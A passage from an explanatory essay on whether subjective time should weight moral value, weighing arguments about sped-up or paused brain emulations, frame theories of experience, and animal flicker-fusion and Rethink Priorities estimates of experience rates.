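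Mogensen replies that the model's lack of a clock is a well-known gap. Critics of the computational theory of mind, such as the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port, have long objected that thinking happens in real time and that a model without time cannot fully describe it. Defenders usually answer by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Both sides treat the model as incomplete without some account of timing, so we cannot infer that timing doesn't matter just because the model leaves it out.

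More recent work on machine consciousness treats the question as open. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, survey fourteen challenges to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, including the claim that physical time matters. They mention a proposal that correct timing is part of what defines a computation. They think this conflicts with some computational theories as stated, but not with their underlying idea, and does not rule out digital consciousness. If the proposal is right and the timing has to be correct by an outside clock, Simone's fast and slow runs are different computations, and we can no longer assume that all her copies have the same experiences.

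In a comment on Mogensen's working paper, Michael St. Jules tried to make the case without appealing to computation. He imagined two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one of them in half the time. Signals travel twice as fast in that brain, and the gaps between firings are half as long. St. Jules thinks any plausible theory should imply that both brains have the same amount of pleasure and pain. He limits the claim to experiences, and does not think that living faster makes a person's wish to marry or to see less suffering in the world matter more.

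Mogensen answered that any description of the brains that leaves out time is incomplete in the same way as a Turing machine. St. Jules asked which fact about consciousness such a description fails to explain, and Mogensen could name only the fact that experience unfolds in time. He conceded that his objection shows that one argument for the runs being equal is bad, but does not show that they are unequal. He also agreed that one may doubt whether it matters ethically how experience unfolds in clock time.

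*The Subject in Subjective Time* gives a positive reason to think that slowing a brain down doesn't give it more experience. If a brain processes 100 molecules of a hormone at half speed, it has still processed 100 molecules. We could get a larger total by adding up, over clock time, the amount being processed at each instant, because each molecule would then count for longer. Nobody measures hormones that way, and the thesis questions why we should measure experience that way.

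One possible answer is that pain is more like a fever than an amount of hormone. Someone with a temperature of 39 degrees for two days has had twice as much fever as someone who has it for one, and a clock is the right way to measure that. The thesis partly concedes this, since it says that a level of happiness seems different from an amount of consciousness.

Its main proposal is that well-being matters because it happens to somebody, so we should ask how much of that person's mental life it takes up. When a mind runs twice as fast, twice as much of its life passes in each second. Multiplying well-being at each moment by this rate and integrating over time gives the same formula as the subjective total, ∫ s(t) i(t) dt. According to the thesis, Mogensen's main worry was that we may be our feelings rather than our thoughts, which would leave no separate stream of thought to measure the feelings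 against.

### Steps and pauses

If experience came in separate steps, it would be natural to count them, and Simone's runs would be equal. In a comment on Mogensen's forum post, Vasco Grilo suggested something similar, that conscious experience on a digital computer could be a sum of discrete states instead of a continuous flow. But his way of counting makes the runs unequal, because he assumes that time itself comes in tiny units and that a mind is in one state for each unit. In his example, an experience of four states, two of them conscious, has a welfare of 2. At half speed, each state fills two units of time, so there are eight states, four of them conscious, and the welfare is 4.

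Discreteness is therefore not enough to support subjective time. The runs contain the same number of program steps but take different numbers of units of physical time. Mogensen pointed out in reply that these steps and units need not coincide, because one moment of experience could be made up of many units of physical time.

St. Jules raised a more awkward possibility for anyone who counts clock time. If moments of experience were instantaneous, with gaps between them, they would take up no clock time at all. A lifetime of pain would then have a duration of zero, and the only sensible way to measure it would be to count the moments. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he needed to think more about. He compared it with events that have a probability of zero but could still happen, which also cause trouble for otherwise plausible rules. St. Jules himself asked whether any evidence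 could settle whether experience is like this.

Another reader of the forum post argued from how processors work. Lowering a processor's clock speed makes it wait longer between steps, but signals still travel through it at the same speed. If Simone experiences nothing during the wait, the wait should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

Suppose each step keeps the circuits busy for one nanosecond, and a pain takes a billion steps. With a step every two nanoseconds, the pain lasts two seconds by the clock. With a step every ten nanoseconds, it lasts ten seconds. In both runs the circuits are busy for one second. If Simone feels pain only while they are busy, each run contains one second of pain, so even someone who counts clock time can agree that the runs are equal.

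For that reason, the reply gives the principle little support. It makes the runs equal in clock time only if we leave out the pauses, and it works for only one way of changing speed. If the engineers use transistors that switch twice as fast, the busy time halves as well, and the two measures disagree again. They also disagree if a machine runs Simone slowly because it has few processors and must calculate her neurons one after another, with no idle time. And we don't know that the pauses are empty. A memory chip keeps its contents between steps, and perhaps an experience persists in a similar way.

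Campero and colleagues repeat a puzzle from Shiller that makes this hard to believe for long pauses. If someone stops a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, does the experience last the whole time, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause? If pain persists while the program is stopped, an operator who pauses Simone for 1,000 years while she is in pain makes her suffer for all that time, and she will not know afterwards that anything happened.

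It is more natural to say that she feels nothing, but this causes a different problem for people who count clock time. If they also think that a slow run has no empty pauses, then a mind in constant pain suffers for a full hour per clock hour at s = 1, s = 0.001 and s = 0.000001, but the total suddenly drops to zero at s = 0. In subjective time, the total shrinks steadily towards zero as the machine slows.

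People who count clock time could reply that a mind must run at some minimum speed to be conscious. That may be true of brains, but it would be surprising if Simone's copies lost consciousness below a certain speed while still going through all her thoughts.

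## What subjective duration could consist in

To compare a human's pain with an emulation's in subjective time, we need a quantity that both minds have, that we can measure in the same units, and that is worth caring about for its own sake. Mogensen argues that no known account of felt duration meets the last condition, though he admits he cannot show that none ever will.

### Felt length

Subjective duration could most obviously be a length that the sufferer feels, just as she feels how intense the pain is. Lee calls this the phenomenal metric view. It holds that every stretch of consciousness has a "phenomenal duration", which is part of what the experience is like and measures, at least roughly, how long it feels. A fast mind would have more phenomenal duration per second of clock time. If this property existed, a felt minute would presumably be the same amount for an emulation as for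 a human, and someone in pain would understandably care how many felt minutes the pain lasted.

Lee denies that everything a person experiences at a given moment shares one felt length, partly because of an illusion that psychologists call the oddball effect. When people watch a series of identical images with a different one in the middle, the odd one seems to last longer than it does. In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, the philosopher Ian Phillips (2013) describes a version in which a red circle shown for 800 milliseconds seems to last as long as the black circles before and after it, which are shown for 1,050. If all of consciousness shared one felt length, an oddball should make everything else the person is experiencing at that moment seem longer too. Lee cites evidence from Pariyadath and Eagleman that this does not happen. An odd sound seems longer, but a light that flickers at the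 same time does not seem to flicker more slowly.

Defenders could reply that each sense has its own felt duration. Lee then asks how many streams a mind is supposed to contain, if each can stretch separately. His evidence is limited because the illusions involve fractions of a second in brains running at their usual speed, whereas speeding up an emulation speeds up all its senses together. The experiments suggest that humans lack a single inner measure of duration, but they do not show that a faster mind would have no more experience than a slower one.

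A deeper argument concerns how experience is put together. Lee holds what he calls the atomic view, that the brain gathers information over a short period and then represents the whole pattern at once. When someone hears two notes, a single experience presents one as earlier than the other, though it is natural to think that the experience has two parts, one for each note, in the same order as the notes. Such an experience, or atom, may last for some time and overlap with its neighbours, but it contains no shorter experiences. An atom can present a note as long or short, but a five-minute pain is only a series of atoms, and the series has no felt length.

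This leads to what Lee calls the paradox of subjective time. He imagines two people called Quickly and Slowly, after how fast the world seems to each of them. A one-second tone sounds as long to Slowly as a two-second tone does to Quickly. Suppose both have a pain of the same constant intensity for five minutes by the clock. Slowly seems to go through twice as much pain. Yet the two feel the same pain at every instant, and if the atomic view is right, a long pain consists only of what it is like at each instant. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes and may believe afterwards that more time went by, but those are facts about other mental states, not the pain.

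Lee thinks the only kind of felt length left is how long a pain seems when the sufferer looks back on it. He concedes that this is a poor guide to how bad the pain was. The impression can change within moments, and someone disoriented by severe pain may have no impression at all. Few patients would be reassured if a doctor promised to make a painful operation seem short only after it was over. Lee accepts these problems. He also accepts that amounts of pain, which almost every theory of welfare relies on, may not be well defined.

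Readers who reject the atomic view can avoid this conclusion. The philosopher Barry Dainton, for example, holds that hearing a melody is a process with the hearing of each note as a part, and Lee grants that felt length fits easily into that picture. Lee's draft argues only briefly for atomism and refers to his other work for the rest. He returned to the subject in a 2017 handbook chapter. According to *The significance of temporal experience*, Phillips's introduction to the handbook, the chapter examines the idea that we experience durations relative to the rate of some process inside us. Lee finds serious difficulties with this idea too, and it remains a puzzle how two people could differ as Quickly and Slowly do without either being under an illusion.

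### The speed of thought

People who survive car crashes or bad falls often report that time slowed down. Noyes and Kletti interviewed survivors in the 1970s. According to Phillips, 78 per cent of those who had believed they were about to die reported a change in the passage of time, almost always a slowing, and 68 per cent said their thoughts had sped up. One student whose car went out of control said the few seconds before it stopped seemed like five minutes. But Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities mentions an unpublished survey in which only 15 of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft said time had seemed to slow.

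Phillips explains the reports by proposing that we perceive how long outside events last relative to our own thinking, imagining and remembering. If far more thoughts than usual fit into a one-second fall, the fall seems long. This also explains why survivors say both that the world slowed down and that their minds raced, since they can describe the same change taking either their thoughts or the world as the standard. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila has a similar theory, but in his, people notice their speed indirectly, for instance from how often they can shift attention or begin a new action. Mogensen calls both versions cognitivism.

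In *Attention to the Passage of Time*, Phillips (2012) extends the idea to ordinary life. In one experiment he discusses, people dealt cards for 42 seconds and then estimated how long they had spent. Those who put all the cards in one pile guessed 53 seconds on average, those who sorted by colour guessed 43, and those who sorted by suit guessed 31. Phillips suggests that harder sorting happens mostly outside awareness and leaves fewer conscious thoughts to measure time by, though he calls this highly speculative. The experiment also measured only judged duration, which may differ from subjective duration. Mogensen cites studies using sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's estimates of how long a sound lasted were unrelated to their reports of time passing quickly or slowly.

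Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman tested in 2007 whether frightened people experience more per second. They reasoned that if time slows down for someone, she should be able to see changes that are normally too fast to see. Their subjects jumped from a raised platform and, while falling, watched a display that alternated slightly too quickly for a person at rest to make out. They could not make it out during the fall either. Afterwards they judged that their own fall had lasted much longer than someone else's. The researchers concluded that fear changes how people remember the fall, and found no evidence that time ran slowly during it.

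Phillips objects that this assumes a link between felt duration and sharper senses. On his theory, thoughts speed up while vision stays the same, so the display should not become readable. The result still counts against the idea that fear speeds up the whole brain, as a higher speed-up factor would require.

Mogensen argues that even if cognitivism correctly explains the feeling of duration, that feeling does not matter in itself. A burn is no worse merely because the victim's thoughts run faster than usual relative to the events around her. Racing thoughts may draw her attention to the burn or make her expect disaster, and either could make it hurt more, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense. His view of this case is hard to dispute. One could object that a description of pain in terms of neurons would also leave us indifferent, although pain obviously matters. Mogensen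 replies that cognitivism describes felt duration in terms of thoughts and perceptions, which we know from the inside, so our indifference to that description is better evidence than our indifference to one about neurons.

Cognitivism also gives us no way to compare very different minds. Phillips measures time by the amount of conscious mental activity, but thoughts do not come in standard units. Human minds may be similar enough for this not to matter much. Mogensen compares asking which of two unlike minds has had more mental activity to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

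### Counting frames

If conscious experience came in separate frames, like a film, we could count them. The naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in the nineteenth century that our basic standard for measuring time is the rate at which such moments follow one another. In a modern version by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, whatever appears within one frame seems to take one unit of subjective time.

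There is some evidence for frames. In films, a turning wheel can seem to spin backwards because the camera catches it just short of a full rotation each time, and people sometimes see the same thing with a spinning disc in steady light. Mogensen also describes an experiment by Herzog and colleagues in which people watched a stream of vertical lines containing small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled if they came within 450 milliseconds. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the last two were closer together. This makes sense if the brain processes the lines in blocks of about 450 milliseconds and the last shift fell into a new block.

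Other researchers link frames to the brain's alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second. A minute of pain would contain about 130 frames by the first estimate and about 600 by the second, so anyone counting frames must first decide which kind to count. The psychologist Peter White reviewed the evidence and was not persuaded that frames exist.

Mogensen finds the frame theory plausible as an account of felt duration, but he doubts that the number of frames matters, mainly because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind might have no frames, infinitely many, or a single one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. On the last option, a stretch of consciousness spent entirely in pain would be no worse if it lasted eight hours than if it lasted one second. We could count frames for minds that have them and use clock time for the rest, but then we would need a rate for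 converting frames into seconds.

So if more frames make a pain worse, it must be for a further reason. Mogensen considers two. A mind with more frames per second may notice brief peaks that a slower one averages out, and some philosophers think badness rises faster than intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain switches rapidly between 2 and 8. If a mind feels only the average, 5, its pain has a badness of 25 throughout, but if it feels every switch, the average badness is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. The argument depends on a guess about how pains blur together, and it doesn't apply to a steady pain.

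The other possible reason is that there may be gaps between frames in which the person feels nothing. She need not notice them, because each frame could present the pain as continuous. If each frame lasts x and each gap lasts y, she is in pain for a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. Packing the frames closer together can raise this fraction to 1 at most, which multiplies the pain by

(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

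If frames lasted 40 milliseconds and gaps lasted 10, the limit would be 1.25. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. A million times as much pain would be possible only if ordinary people were conscious for at most a millionth of their waking lives, which is less than a tenth of a second per day.

Even this small increase occurs only if the frames stay the same length as they become more frequent. If an emulation moves to hardware on which everything runs a thousand times faster, its frames and gaps both shrink a thousandfold and it is still in pain for 80 per cent of the time, so there is no gain. As Mogensen says, this explanation amounts to counting clock time more carefully. The limit therefore does not apply to someone who thinks each frame counts equally however short it is, but they still have to explain why it does.

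### The rate of computation

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's examples suggest using the speed of the processing behind the mind, which nobody has to feel. For an emulation, this speed is easy to define. The program models a brain, and each update moves the model forward by a fixed amount of the brain's own time. If that amount is a tenth of a millisecond, 10,000 updates make one subjective second, whether the computer takes a second or a millisecond to run them.

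A digital mind that is not a copy of a brain has no such built-in scale. Counting operations does not provide one, because a programmer could rewrite the code to need half as many without halving the mind's pain. The processor's clock rate is no better, because the same program might run on one fast chip or on thousands of slow ones in parallel. Comparing abilities with a human's may give several answers, since a mind might recognize faces a thousand times faster than we do but make plans at our speed. We can say that one copy of such a mind runs twice as fast as another, but not how fast either one runs relative to a human.

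Several objections to felt duration do not apply to this notion. Lee denies that felt length is the amount of information passing through consciousness, because closing your eyes greatly reduces that amount without making time seem to pass faster, and because hearing distinguishes finer intervals than vision without seeming slower. But closing your eyes does not slow your brain down. Continuous minds are not a problem either, since one continuous process can run twice as fast as another even if neither has parts to count.

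Mogensen's point about racing thoughts also depends on the pain staying the same while the thoughts speed up. In a fast emulation, the processes that produce the pain speed up as well. Phillips imagines a planet where everything happens twice as fast as on Earth, including what goes on in people's heads, and he thinks its inhabitants would be aware of duration exactly as we are. An emulation in an equally fast virtual world would be in the same position. Its thoughts would not be racing relative to anything it could perceive, so we cannot use the objection to counting racing thoughts to decide how to count its pain.

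Lee's paradox is harder to avoid. If a fast mind and a slow one are in equally intense pain for the same five minutes, and each moment of one matches a moment of the other, the fast mind's extra processing seems to add nothing to what it feels. A defender of the principle can answer that pairing off the moments does not show how much pain there is, as with Mogensen's one-second and two-second pains. This answer means the pairing does not prove the pains are equal, but it gives no reason to think the fast mind's pain is twice as bad.

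The computational notion also loses much of what made subjective time attractive. Mogensen attributes the appeal of felt duration to the idea that how well someone's life goes depends on her own perspective, and nobody can tell from the inside how fast her processing runs. Defenders of the computational notion therefore need a separate claim, that running the same computation produces the same amount of experience at any speed. That claim is at issue in the case of Simone's simulated lives.

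### Comparing animals

Animals already raise the problem of comparing minds of different design. One popular measure is the flicker-fusion rate, the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look steady. This is about 60 flickers per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher (a small songbird), roughly 200 to 350 for honeybees and flies, and 15 for the leatherback turtle. If we treated these figures as speeds of experience, an hour of pain by the clock would be nearly two and a half subjective hours for the flycatcher and 15 subjective minutes for the turtle.

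Flicker fusion and reaction times are both doubtful measures of subjective duration. Flicker fusion measures eyesight, and a test of the animal's hearing might give a different result. If cognitivism is right, sharp vision is also weak evidence of how fast an animal thinks. Reaction times depend partly on body size, because small muscles move faster than large ones. Some flies startle within 5 milliseconds, but a reflex like this may not involve consciousness.

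Schukraft tries to avoid these problems by combining 13 measures drawn from neurology, reaction times and the way senses merge events that occur close together in time. His estimate, published by Rethink Priorities, is that typical rates of experience differ across species by a factor of at most 100, with humans near the middle and songbirds and honeybees at 2 to 10 times the human rate. He is about 70 per cent confident in the fairly modest claim that some animals experience time at least twice as fast as others for at least half of their waking lives. He thought that new evidence, most of it obtainable with existing technology, could move that confidence below 50 or above 90 per cent.

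That claim does not mention morality, yet Schukraft also describes the 70 per cent as the chance of morally relevant differences, because he counts a difference in experienced time as genuine, rather than illusory, only if it affects the moral value of events. Mogensen disputes that step in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, so he puts the chance of morally relevant differences at only 10 to 30 per cent. If he also gave a 70 per cent chance that experienced time varies, his range would imply a 14 to 43 per cent chance that the variation matters morally, given that it exists. He would give less weight than Schukraft to the welfare of fast animals such as the flycatcher and more to that of slow ones such as the turtle.
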